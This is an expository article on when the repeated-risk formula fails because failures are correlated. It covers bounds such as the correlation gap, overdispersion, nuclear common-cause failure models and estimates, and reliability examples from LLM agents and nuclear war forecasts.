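# When repeated risks are not independent: common causes, clustered errors and timed attacks

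## The formula for repeated risk and its assumptions

Many systems face the same danger repeatedly, with a small chance of failing each time. An aircraft lands thousands of times, a chatbot answers millions of queries, and the nuclear powers have to get through every year without a war. If the chance of failure on each occasion is p, the chance of at least one failure in T occasions is 1 − (1 − p)^T. Engineers, forecasters and people who argue about the safety of AI all use this formula. But it holds only under conditions that real systems often violate, and the true chance can then be a few per cent when the formula gives near-certainty, or the reverse.

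A *round* is one occasion on which the system can fail, such as a decision, a query, a trip or a demand on a safety device. T is the number of rounds, and the *failure count*, N, is the number of rounds that fail. The *average failure rate*, p, is the share of rounds that fail, averaged over the conditions in which it was measured.

### Deriving the formula

To come through T rounds unharmed, a system has to survive the first, then survive the second having survived the first, and so on to the last. The chance of managing all of it is the product of the chances at each step, as long as each of those takes the earlier survivals as given. Write λ_t for the chance that round t fails when no earlier round has failed. Then

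P(no failure in T rounds) = (1 − λ_1) × (1 − λ_2) × … × (1 − λ_T).

This is true of any sequence of rounds, even when the rounds depend on one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the general rule for AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps.

Two assumptions turn the product into the familiar formula. One is *independence*: learning that some rounds failed does not change the chance that others fail. A clean record up to round t then carries no news about round t, and λ_t is just p_t, the plain chance that this round fails. The other assumption is that all the p_t equal the same number p. The product collapses to (1 − p)^T, and the chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

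P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^T.

If a system fails once in 10,000 rounds on average, its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is 0.9999^10,000, or 36.8%, so its chance of failing at least once is 63.2%. The expected number of failures is Tp = 1, which is an average over many runs. In 36.8% of runs there are no failures, in another 36.8% there is exactly one, and in the remaining 26.4% there are two or more, which brings the average up to 1.

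When p is small, 1 − p is very nearly e^(−p), which gives a handier version:

P(at least one failure) ≈ 1 − e^(−Tp).

For the example, the approximation gives 1 − 1/e, which is within two thousandths of a percentage point of the exact answer. The approximate risk depends only on the product Tp, so a system with a tenth of the risk per round that runs for ten times as many rounds has the same total risk. While Tp is well below 1, the total risk is roughly Tp. In the example, it is about 1% after 100 rounds and 9.5% after 1,000, passes 50% at round 6,932 and reaches 95% at about round 30,000.

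The expected count requires fewer assumptions than the other results here. Averages add whether or not the rounds are independent, so N averages Tp in either case. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the count this way, treating expected safety failures in deployment as proportional to the number of queries. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the test queries match the real ones.

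### The formula in use

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces a well-known version of the calculation to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is right 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of the time, and longer answers are right less often. People have used this to predict a firm limit on what language models can do.

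The same formula is used for nuclear war. The profile *Nuclear weapons* by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, collects published estimates of the yearly risk and converts each into a probability by 2100. A yearly risk of 1.00% becomes 53.18%, which is the result of repeating the risk for about 75 years. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* gives 1 in 33 by 2100 for a yearly risk of 0.04%, and near-certainty for 5%. A footnote in the 80,000 Hours profile calls independence between years "a decent but imperfect assumption" that may inflate the results where the original forecast covered a short period. For example, experts surveyed in 2005 gave estimates for the decade to 2014 that work out at 2.21% a year. The decade passed without a nuclear attack, and the same yearly risk, carried forward to 2100, gives 81.50%. Marginal Revolution's *Cumulative probabilities for nuclear war*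 (2022), which passes on figures from Max Roser, warns readers not to take them as exact about independence and offers them as a way of showing that cumulative risk matters.

The LessWrong post *the role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty* retracts its author's earlier calculation of the risk from SketchyBot, an imaginary AI system with a 5% chance of destroying the world in a month. The earlier calculation put the risk of running SketchyBot for five years at 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. But the 5% may be our credence that we live in an unlucky world, where SketchyBot kills everybody on the first day, rather than a lucky one, where it is completely safe. In that case, running it for five years carries a 5% risk, the same as running it for one day.

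### What the formula packs together

The compounding calculation requires the months to be independent, as one commenter on the post pointed out. The post had first said that *aleatory* uncertainty (real randomness in the world) compounds and *epistemic* uncertainty (not knowing which account of the world is true) does not. That is close, but another commenter gave a good counterexample. Suppose that switching the system on is a random draw that leaves it aligned with probability 95% and hostile with probability 5%. The randomness is real, but the risk doesn't compound because the draw happens only once. The calculation fails when all the months share a hidden condition, whether that condition was set at random or is only unknown to us.

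An unknown failure rate is a hidden condition of this kind. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is the same every year, but we don't know whether it is Open Nuclear Network's 0.04% or its 5%, and think each equally likely. The average rate is 2.52% a year, which the formula converts to a risk of 85% over 75 years. The correct figure is about 50%, the average of the 75-year risks at the two rates. Each year without war is evidence for the low rate, so the years are not independent when the rate is unknown, even if they would be independent once we knew it.

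The outcome of one round can also directly affect later rounds. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models the plan and knowledge needed for a long task, so that they could fail only in execution. The models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own earlier mistakes. Increasing model size alone did not fix this, but letting the models reason before answering reduced it. Wang and colleagues cite a similar pattern in coding agents, whose edits eventually succeed 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This is weaker evidence because hard tasks can cause both the first failure and the second. Sinha's team ruled out that explanation by inserting the errors themselves.

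Unequal rates alone make little difference to the formula when the rates are small. If the rounds are independent but the rates vary, the chance of survival is somewhat lower than (1 − p)^T, where p is the average rate, but for small rates the gap is negligible. If half the rounds in the running example carried no risk and the other half carried a risk of 2 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure would still be 63.2%. The gap is noticeable when the rates are large. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) compared the formula with data on models that had to satisfy ten linked constraints in assessing a medical trial. For Qwen3 32B, whose average accuracy was 80.83%, the formula predicts a perfect score on 11.90% of trials, and the observed figure was 8.80%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 98.88%, the prediction was 89.35% and the result 88.99%. The paper attributes the deviations to correlated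 errors and to differences in the number of valid trials. But errors clustered in the same trials would produce more perfect scores than predicted, and both models had fewer. Uneven difficulty would lower the number of perfect scores. If Qwen3 32B always met five of the constraints and met each of the other five 61.66% of the time, it would score perfectly on 8.9% of trials with no correlation between errors.

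Arbuzov and colleagues object to LeCun's argument on the grounds that only 5% to 10% of tokens are consequential and that the error rate on the rest falls toward zero as context builds up. Concentrating the risk in a few tokens does not by itself make a long answer more likely to be correct. If the average error rate stays at 1% but all the risk falls on nine tokens in every hundred, the chance of a hundred tokens without an error drops slightly, from 37% to 35%. The chance improves if, as they also claim, consequential tokens become rarer as the text gets longer, because the average error rate then falls. They present this claim as a hypothesis drawn from other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

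Rates that change during a run do matter when someone extrapolates from a short run to a long one. In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* that a constant failure rate fitted data from the research organisation METR on agents doing software and research tasks. At a constant rate, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord withdrew the claim in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which every model's failure rate falls as the task proceeds. On a curve like Hamilton's, the chance of completing two days' work is about 35%. The correction lowers the estimate for shorter tasks. At a tenth of the original length, the chance of success is about 84%, compared with 93% at a constant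 rate. Ord had already noted in the earlier essay that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern even if each task had a constant rate, so the fall need not mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works.

Falling rates also weaken the most sweeping version of the argument, which uses no numbers. The post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* claims, "If your technique mostly works, it will surely fail", because we will see all the situations. With a constant p above zero, that is true in the long run. But if a yearly risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the chance of never failing is about 82%.

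Finally, the formula does not account for someone choosing the rounds. One commenter on the SketchyBot post imagined an otherwise safe system that fails on 1% of all possible questions. The commenter pointed out that for a user who doesn't know which questions those are, the risk compounds as in the formula. Someone looking for the bad questions needs to find only one. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) distinguishes p, the average chance of failure over the starting conditions that the environment produces, from f(x), the chance of failure from one particular starting condition x. An opponent who controls x will choose a condition where f is highest, and f can reach 1 somewhere even when p is tiny.

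### Two meanings of p

That contrast holds even without an opponent. The *conditional failure rate*, h_t, is the chance of failure in round t given everything that happened before. The λ_t of the derivation is the average of h_t over all histories with no failure yet. Suppose a self-driving car fails on 1 icy trip in 100 and never on a dry road, and 1 trip in 100 is icy. Its average failure rate is 1 in 10,000. After a week of hard frost, the conditional rate for the next morning's trip is close to 1 in 100, and in July it is zero. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes the same point about a system that watches for people on the tracks. A sensitivity of 99.9999% means at most one miss in a million in the operating environment that its testers expected, but it gives no guarantee for a given foggy night.

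The failure rate after a clean record equals the average rate in every round only if past results don't help predict the next one, which requires the rounds to be independent and to share a single, known rate. Otherwise, confusing the two rates can cause large errors. Suppose a system fails in 1 round in 10,000 while its record is clean and in 1 round in 100 once it has failed, an exaggerated version of what Sinha and colleagues saw. Its chance of at least one failure in 10,000 rounds is still 63.2%, because the higher rate applies only after the first failure. But the expected number of failures is about 37, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 1 in 10,000. A tester who counted failures over many such runs would find an average rate of about 37 in 10,000, put it into the formula and wrongly conclude that at least one failure was virtually certain.

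### Linked failures and wrong averages

The formula can go wrong in two ways in the icy city. First, failures can be linked even when p is right. If icy trips occur at random, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 trips is the usual 63.2%. If instead one in every hundred stretches of 10,000 trips is entirely icy and the rest are dry, the average rate and expected count stay the same, but the chance of any failure in a stretch falls to about 1%, with around a hundred failures when there are any. Second, p can be wrong for the trips that occur, even if the trips are independent. If the operator moves the car to a colder city where half of all trips are icy, the failure rate becomes 1 in 200. The operator should then expect 50 failures in 10,000 trips, and at least one is practically certain.

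Clustered errors are easy to confuse with an underestimated average error rate. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) sensibly calls the formula an intuition pump, but then warns that the chance of a flawless output can fall below the formula's figure when errors cluster, because one misread constraint causes errors in later items. If the average rate is held fixed, clustering raises the chance of a flawless output, because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer outputs. The cascade in the paper's example adds errors. Someone who measured the error rate on single items, each with a correct context, would miss those later errors and set the average too low. The expected number of errors, Tp, distinguishes the two problems, since correcting the average changes it and accounting for dependence does not.

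## What dependence changes when the average rate is right

Even if the average rate is correct, and every round of the running example fails with probability 1 in 10,000, the failures may come singly, in small groups or all at once. The formula assumes one particular pattern.

### Three patterns with the same average

The expected number of failures is Tp for every pattern, because averages add however the failures are linked.

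The chance of at least one failure does depend on the pattern, but only within limits. It can't be lower than p, because the first round alone fails with probability p. It can't be higher than Tp either. N is at least 1 in every run that contains a failure, so the average of N is at least the share of such runs. No probability exceeds 1, so

p ≤ P(at least one failure) ≤ min(1, Tp).

The upper limit is known as Boole's inequality or the union bound. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) notes that it is the best possible limit when nothing is known about the dependence.

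In the running example, the limits are 0.01% and 100%. A single shared shock, such as a corrupted update, reaches the lower limit if it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring and makes every round fail. This is the simplest case of common-cause failure. Software that fails when a counter overflows, once every 10,000 rounds, reaches the upper limit. If nobody knows the counter's starting value, each round is equally likely to be the one that fails, so each has a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But a run of 10,000 rounds always contains exactly one failure, so a failure in one round rules out failures in the others.

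| Pattern | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures in runs that have any | Chance of ten or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rounds | 63.2% | 1.58 | about 1 in 9 million |
| Shared shock | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Overflowing counter | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The expected number of failures, Tp, is 1 for all three patterns. In each row, it equals the chance of at least one failure multiplied by the average number of failures in runs that have any. So at a fixed average rate, runs with failures can become rarer only if they contain more failures on average.

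### The correlation gap

The counter raises the chance of at least one failure from 63.2% to 100%, a factor of 1.58. No other choice of p, T or linkage can raise it by a noticeably larger factor.

To see why, write m for Tp. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), independent rounds all survive with probability at most e^(−m). They therefore produce at least one failure with probability at least 1 − e^(−m). If m is 1 or more, that probability is at least 1 − 1/e, while the most that any linkage can produce is 1. If m is below 1, the most that any linkage can produce is m. The curve 1 − e^(−m) rises from 0 at m = 0 to 1 − 1/e at m = 1, and it flattens as it rises, so it lies above the straight line between those two points, which is (1 − 1/e)m. In both cases,

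highest possible chance ÷ independent chance ≤ 1/(1 − 1/e) = e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.582.

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009) named a more general version of this ratio the *correlation gap* in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*. They studied planners who know how likely each customer is to need a service, but not how those needs depend on one another. The correlation gap is the expected cost under the worst possible dependence divided by the expected cost under independence. They proved that it never exceeds e/(e − 1) when each further event adds no more cost than it would have added to a smaller set of events. "At least one failure" is a cost of this kind, because failures after the first add nothing to it. Their worst-case example has n events with probability 1/n each, which is the running example when n is 10,000.

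So the running example is almost the worst case for the formula. The gap between the formula and the upper limit is smaller when Tp is far from 1. After 1,000 rounds the formula gives 9.5% and the upper limit is 10%. After 30,000 rounds they are 95% and 100%.

The factor of 1.58 applies to the chance of failure, not to the chance of survival, which drops from 36.8% to zero with the counter. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint on the reliability of AI agents that work together, encounters the same problem. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, independence gives a 31.6% chance that all four succeed. Without assuming independence, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

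When the average rate is right, the formula can overstate the chance of at least one failure by a factor of thousands, but it can't understate it by more than a factor of 1.58. In the shared shock example, the chance is 0.01% but the formula gives 63.2%, which is about 6,300 times as high.

It would be natural to hope that checking the rounds in pairs would narrow these limits. It barely helps with the upper one. Ramachandra and Natarajan proved that if every pair of rounds is independent and all the rates are equal, the chance of at least one failure can still reach Tp − (T − 1)p², as long as that is no more than 1. In the running example this is 99.99%. The pattern behind it is strange but simple:

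- With probability 1 in 100 million, every round fails.
- With probability 99.99%, exactly one round fails, and each round is equally likely to be the one.
- Otherwise, nothing fails.

Any two rounds fail together with probability 1 in 100 million, the same as if all the rounds were independent, so a tester who checked only pairs would find nothing wrong. Checking pairs is more useful for some other kinds of harm. *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (Ramachandra, 2026) constructs a measure of harm with diminishing increments for which ruling out dependence between pairs lowers the worst case by the full factor of e/(e − 1) in the limit of many events.

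### Why shared causes usually lower the chance of any failure

Most shared causes change the risk of every round in the same direction. Frost makes every trip more dangerous, and a faulty update makes every query more likely to go wrong. Failures linked in this way are usually *positively associated*. Löwe and Vermet (2014) give the standard definition in *Large deviation upper bounds for sums of positively associated indicators*. Failures are positively associated if the covariance is zero or positive for every pair of quantities that never decrease when more rounds fail.

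It follows that a clean record is good news, or at least not bad news. Surviving round t and surviving all the rounds before it are both things that more failures can only spoil. Under positive association, having done the second can't make the first less likely. So λ_t, the chance that round t fails after a clean record, is at most p. Multiplying the survival chances together gives

P(no failure in T rounds) ≥ (1 − p)^T,

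and the true chance of at least one failure is no higher than the formula's.

Löwe and Vermet also note that independent events are positively associated, as are any quantities that can only increase as those events occur. If frost, dust and power cuts occur independently, and each can cause a round to fail but never prevent a failure, then the failures are positively associated even though many rounds share the same frost.

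In some systems, dependence can raise the chance of at least one failure above the formula's, although still by no more than a factor of 1.58. Suppose a part wears out after roughly 10,000 rounds and the operator then replaces it. A long spell without a failure makes the next failure more likely, so the part behaves more like the counter than the shared shock. A shared cause can also harm some rounds and protect others. For example, rain might blind a car's camera but keep pedestrians at home.

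### Variance and overdispersion

Linkage does its damage in the spread of the failure count. Let X_t be 1 if round t fails and 0 if it doesn't, so that N is the sum of all the X_t. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Each X_t has variance p(1 − p). If every pair of rounds has correlation ρ, each pair has covariance ρp(1 − p). There are T(T − 1)/2 pairs, so

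Var(N) = Tp(1 − p)[1 + (T − 1)ρ].

If the correlation differs between pairs, ρ is the average over all pairs. The part outside the square brackets is the variance for independent rounds. When ρ is positive, the count's variance is larger than this, which statisticians call *overdispersion*.

In the running example, a correlation of only 0.001 makes the variance 11 times larger and raises the standard deviation from 1 failure to 3.3. One reason such a small correlation has this effect is that p is so small. If one round has failed, the correlation raises the chance that any other given round fails from 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000. The other reason is that there are about 50 million pairs of rounds. In a run of 100 rounds, the same correlation would add only 10% to the variance.

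The formula also fits the two extreme patterns. Under the shared shock, ρ is 1 and the variance is 9,999. With the counter, ρ is −1/9,999, which makes the term in square brackets zero. The variance is then zero, as it should be, because the count never varies.

We can infer much less from the correlation about the chance of at least one failure. If one run in twelve contains 12 failures, in rounds picked at random, and the other runs contain none, then ρ is about 0.001 and the chance of at least one failure is 8.3%. If instead all the rounds in a run fail together with probability 1.1 in 10 million, and almost all other runs contain exactly one failure, then ρ is again about 0.001 but the chance is 99.9%. Every pair of rounds in this second pattern is positively correlated, but that is a weaker condition than positive association, and the chance is far above the formula's 63.2%.

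When failures are positively associated and the correlation is very weak, the formula is nearly correct. Löwe and Vermet quote a result by Boutsikas and Koutras that the chance of no failures exceeds the independent figure by at most the sum of the covariances over all pairs. With ρ at 1 in 100,000, that sum is 0.05, so the chance of at least one failure lies between 58.2% and 63.2%. With ρ at 0.001, the sum is 5, which is too large to put any limit on a probability.

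Linkage affects the chance of many failures far more than the chance of at least one. Independent rounds produce ten or more failures about once in 9 million runs. The shared shock does so once in 10,000 runs, which is 900 times as often. In the worst case, ten randomly chosen rounds fail together in one run out of ten, and nothing fails otherwise. The expected count is still 1, but the chance of ten or more failures is 10%. Any higher chance would push the average above 1. Linkage can therefore multiply the chance of ten or more failures by about 900,000, compared with at most 1.58 for the chance of at least one.

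If every pair of rounds is independent, the chance of ten or more failures in this example is at most 1.1%, according to a bound by Schmidt, Siegel and Srinivasan that Ramachandra and Natarajan quote. That rules out the worst cases, but the limit is still about 100,000 times the chance for fully independent rounds.

### Does correlation make systems safer?

Even if shared causes usually lower the chance of at least one failure, whether an operator should welcome them depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures.

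Sometimes the first failure does all the harm. A nuclear war that ends civilisation can't happen twice, so we need only consider the chance that it happens at all. The argument is correct in this case, because at the same average yearly risk, positively associated years give a better chance of reaching 2100 without such a war than independent years do.

If every failure costs the same, as with lost parcels, the expected harm is the cost of one failure times the expected number of failures, Tp, and dependence doesn't change it. Dependence can still matter to a firm that could pay for one lost parcel a year indefinitely but would go bankrupt if it lost 10,000 in the same week.

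The argument fails badly when many failures together do more harm than the same failures spread out. Suppose the harm equals the square of the failure count, N. The average of N² is the variance of N plus (Tp)², so the expected harm is 1 with the counter, 2 with independent rounds and 10,000 with the shared shock. Agrawal and colleagues proved that the all-or-nothing shock is the worst pattern when all the rates are equal and each further failure adds at least as much harm as it would have added to a smaller set. For a system that copes with nine failures and collapses at ten, the worst pattern is instead failures in groups of exactly ten, because failures beyond the tenth add no harm.

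One of their examples shows how expensive it can be to plan for independence when harm accelerates. Ten sites each need a unit of capacity with probability 1/2. Buying nine units in advance costs 9 and buying ten costs 12, but each unit bought at the last minute costs 1,024. A planner who believes the sites are independent buys nine, because the chance that all ten will need capacity is only 1 in 1,024, and the expected total cost is 10. If the sites instead all need capacity together or not at all, still with probability 1/2, the expected cost of buying nine is 521, compared with 12 for buying ten.

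Backups are another case where only joint failure matters. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed. Suppose each agent fails 10% of the time. If the mission needs both to succeed, it fails about 10.5% of the time, compared with 19% if their failures were independent. If the second agent is a backup, and either can save the mission, it fails about 9.5% of the time, compared with 1% under independence. In their preprint, Bhardwaj and colleagues warn about dashboards that multiply reliabilities and display a reassuring number. They are right about backups, but for a chain in which every agent has to succeed, the multiplied figure overstates the risk of failure.

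A link between failures that is harmless, or even helpful, when someone can react after the first one may be disastrous when many cars run at once. If one car makes 10,000 trips in turn and its operator takes it off the road after the first failure, the shared shock causes one failure. If 10,000 cars with the same fault set out on the same morning, the shock causes 10,000 failures.

All of these comparisons hold the average rate fixed, but real decisions usually change it. Installing the same software in every car links their failures, but it may also make each trip safer or more dangerous. The lower chance of a first failure therefore can't be counted as a benefit of shared software without checking whether p has changed.

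Two common measures of risk put the shared shock at opposite extremes. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, recommends applying both to workflows that contain AI. *Value at risk* at the 99% level is the loss that 99% of runs do not exceed, and *expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst 1% of runs. If the loss is the number of failures, the value at risk is 4 for independent rounds, 1 for the counter and 0 for the shared shock, which makes the shared shock look safest. The expected shortfalls, in the same order, are about 4.4, 1 and 100. Perrier mentions the usual criticism that value at risk ignores how bad the losses beyond the threshold are, and all of the shared shock's losses are beyond it.

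## Common-cause failure in reliability engineering

Nuclear engineers have worked on linked failures for decades, mainly because reactors depend on backups. Several pumps, valves or generators can usually do the same safety job, and often only one has to work. If each of three pumps fails 1 time in 1,000 and the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a billion. Engineers stopped trusting such figures because whatever disables one pump can easily disable the other two.

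*The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database in which nine countries pool their records of linked failures. It covers 209,430 group-years, where a group is a set of similar parts doing the same job in one system. On 173 occasions, a shared cause disabled every part in a group. If each group had contained three backups like those above, and operators had tested them every week, there would have been about 11 million tests, and independent failures would have disabled a whole group 0.01 times on average. With two backups per group, the figure would be 11. The comparison is rough because real groups vary in size and some parts fail far more often than 1 time in 1,000. But the 173 failures were not coincidences, because the database counts only failures with a shared cause.

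Risk calculations for American plants have also led to the general conclusion that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the loss of safety systems, according to *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022).

### Causes and coupling factors

*Technical Note*, an article in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that common-cause failures have occurred in nearly all complex systems that use redundancy, but that the term has no standard definition. NUREG/CR-5485, a 1998 guide by Mosleh, Rasmuson and Marshall for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines a common-cause event as the failure of two or more parts at the same time, or within a short interval, as a direct result of a shared cause. Some engineers call it *common-mode failure* when the parts also fail in the same way.

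An event has to meet four criteria, which Ma and Kvarfordt give in the form that the NRC's database uses:

1. Two or more parts of the same system, at the same plant, fail or work less well than they should.
2. The failures come close enough together to put the system's task in doubt.
3. They have a single shared cause, and something links the parts so that the same cause can make the others fail in the same way.
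4. The cause is not the failure of equipment outside the parts themselves.

The last criterion excludes links that engineers already know about. If two pumps draw power from one cable, the risk model should include the cable and its failure rate. The common-cause figures cover only links that are missing from the model.

The third criterion combines the *root cause*, which explains why a part failed, with the *coupling factor*, which explains why the same cause reached other parts. Engineers try to keep the two separate. Coupling factors include a shared design, maintenance crew, location or environment. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) repeats an NRC handbook's example of a pump that failed because maintenance staff had not sealed its control cabinet properly and a steam leak filled the room with moisture. If the same crew had serviced three pumps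 in that room, one leak could stop all three. If the pumps were in separate rooms, the seals would be just as bad, but the leak would stop only one.

Engineers can therefore reduce the risk without finding every root cause. They can put the parts in separate rooms, have different crews maintain them, or buy different designs. People have also tried using different designs for software and AI models. But engineers need to know which coupling factor matters, because a flood in a basement would reach both pumps there even if they were different makes.

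### Beta factors, alpha factors and shocks

The simplest model is the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures strikes every part in the group, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each part fails with probability Q when called on, the chance that all three fail is approximately

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]³.

With Q at 1 in 1,000 and β at 1%, the first term is 1 in 100,000 and the second is slightly less than 1 in a billion. So a shared cause behind only one failure in a hundred makes the loss of all three backups 10,000 times as likely. The first term doesn't depend on the number of backups, so adding a fourth or fifth barely reduces the risk. If engineers make each part ten times as reliable without changing β, the system's risk falls by a factor of ten, instead of the thousand it would fall by if failures were independent.

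In the beta-factor model, a shared cause takes out all the parts or only one. Real causes often stop somewhere in between. Besides the 173 complete failures, Chatri and colleagues count 267 partial ones, in which at least two parts failed completely but not all of them did. The *alpha-factor model* can represent these. For a group of m parts, α_k is the share of failure events in which exactly k parts fail:

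α_k = n_k ÷ (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m),

where n_k is the number of events that took out k parts. The model needs a separate estimate for each k, but the estimates come straight from counting events.

Alpha, a share of events, is easy to confuse with beta, a share of one part's failures. In Ma and Kvarfordt's generic American values for groups of three parts, about 981 of every 1,000 failure events disable one part, 14 disable two and 5 disable all three. These events produce 1,024 part failures, of which about 14 occur in events that disable all three parts. Each part therefore shares 1.4% of its failures with both others, so the β of 1% in the example is realistic.

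The paper puts α_2, the probability that both parts of a redundant pair fail given that at least one does, at about 0.02, down from 0.04 in earlier data. It describes α_2 as the probability that the two parts fail together, which leaves out the condition that at least one has failed. If each part fails 1 time in 1,000, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 24,000.

The table gives the chance that every part in a group fails when called on, if each part fails 1 time in 1,000. The last column uses Ma and Kvarfordt's generic values, on the assumption that operators test all the parts in a group together.

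| Parts in the group | Independent | β = 1% | Generic American alpha factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 73,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 103,000 |

According to the American figures, adding a third backup divides the risk by three, and adding a fourth lowers it by less than a third. If failures were independent, each addition would divide the risk by a thousand.

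Partial failures matter most when one working part isn't enough. If a plant needs two of its three pumps, the generic alpha factors give about a 1 in 17,000 chance of failure. A beta-factor model with the same rate of triple failures gives about 1 in 60,000, because it leaves out the shared causes that stop exactly two pumps.

Shock models start further back, with the events that do the damage. In the *Marshall–Olkin model*, named after the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin, every possible set of parts has its own source of shocks, which arrive at random at a constant rate and destroy exactly that set. Two parts have three sources: one for each part alone, at rates r_1 and r_2, and one that destroys both, at rate r_12. The chance that the first part survives to time x and the second to time y is

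e^(−r_1 x − r_2 y − r_12 max(x, y)),

because the shared shock has to stay away until the later of the two times. While both parts are working, the share of failure events that destroy both is r_12 ÷ (r_1 + r_2 + r_12), which is α_2. The shock model adds the timing of failures and allows unequal parts, so it can represent two generators in a basement and a third on a hill. It also has far more numbers to estimate. Three parts need seven rates and ten parts need 1,023, unless the analyst treats some sets as alike.

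The *binomial failure rate model* avoids this by assuming that a shock reaches every part in the group and that each part then fails independently with probability q. If q is one half, a shock to three parts disables all three with probability 1/8, two with probability 3/8, one with probability 3/8, and none with probability 1/8. Frost in the icy city similarly raises the risk of every trip, though most trips still end safely. Analysts usually add a second kind of shock that always destroys every part, such as a deep flood. The model needs only a few numbers however large the group is, but it assumes that all ordinary shocks are equally severe. Shocks that do no damage leave no record, so analysts have to infer how many there were.

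### American data on shared causes

Ma and Kvarfordt's generic values average over all kinds of causes. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes newer estimates that sort failures into five groups by cause. Each group has its own alpha factors, such as the share of environmental failures that disable two parts at once.

| Cause of failure | Starting estimate compared with the generic value |
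|---|---|
| Inside the part, such as wear | about 50% lower |
| Design, manufacture or installation | about 40–80% higher |
| Environment, such as heat or debris | about 2–3 times higher |
| Human error in operation or maintenance | up to about 25% lower |
| Other or unknown | about 80% lower |

The environmental effect is plausible because hot weather reaches every pump in a building, whereas worn bearings rarely fail on the same day. Once the analysts add data on particular parts, the environmental figures range from no higher than the generic value to 16 times as high. For example, when motor-driven pumps fail to start, the failure disables both pumps of a pair in 1.07% of events overall, compared with 3.47% for environmental causes, 1.94% for human error and 1.52% for design faults. Three of the five causes can exceed the overall figure because it is an average weighted by the number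 of failures from each cause, and the other two causes are below it.

These figures don't show which cause produces the largest number of shared failures. Chatri and colleagues find that human actions in design or operation are the main cause of complete failures, even though the American alpha factors for human error are slightly below average. The two findings are compatible because an alpha factor measures how often a failure spreads once it has occurred. A common kind of failure that seldom spreads can still disable more groups of components than a rare kind that often does. Chatri and colleagues also count design as human action, while the American scheme puts it in a separate category.

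The separate estimates are meant for inspectors who already know what went wrong. If one pump of a pair has failed, the generic alpha factors give about a 4% chance that the same event disabled the other, compared with 0.1% before the first failure was known. NRC guidance adjusts the common-cause probability when a plant's own shortcomings could have affected all the parts in a group. In the terms used for repeated rounds, the inspectors replace an average rate with a conditional one.

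Common-cause failures have become much rarer at American plants. Ma and colleagues count 164 events in 1997–2001, or 32.8 a year, and 13 in 2017–2020, or 3.3 a year. Events that disabled every part in a group fell from five a year to one every two years. The generic alpha factors also roughly halved between the 1991–2005 data and the 1997–2015 data, which means that shared causes became a smaller share of all failures. Better equipment in general therefore can't be the whole explanation.

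This is good for safety but bad for estimation. Two complete failures in four years are consistent with a true rate of anything from 0.06 to 1.8 a year, and analysts have to divide the few events they have among dozens of kinds of part. They fill the gaps with the generic values. For a pair of parts, Ma and Kvarfordt's method amounts to

α_2 ≈ (0.47 + number of shared failures) ÷ (22.9 + number of failure events),

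so the generic value counts for as much as 23 observed events. Their revision of the figures for one type of steam-driven emergency pump shows how fragile the result can be. The first version had 60 failures to start, none of them shared, and put α_2 at 0.57%. They then realised that only five plants had two or more of these pumps. The other plants had one each and could not have lost two, so their failures didn't belong in the count. Removing them left no failures at all, and the estimate went back to the generic 2.05%, more than three times as high, although nothing had changed at any plant.

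Dividing the events by cause as well makes the shortage worse. Wishart and colleagues, of the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, and the reactor maker Westinghouse, found that about a quarter of the estimates by cause had an error factor above 20 and 5% had one above 10,000. An error factor is usually the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, so an estimate with an error factor of 10,000 contains almost no information. Wishart and colleagues also object that the database allows only one cause per event. In one case, the record of the shared failure lists a construction error as the cause, while the records of the two individual failures list an inadequate procedure. Ma and colleagues see some of the same problems and recommend using estimates by type of part rather than by cause for now.

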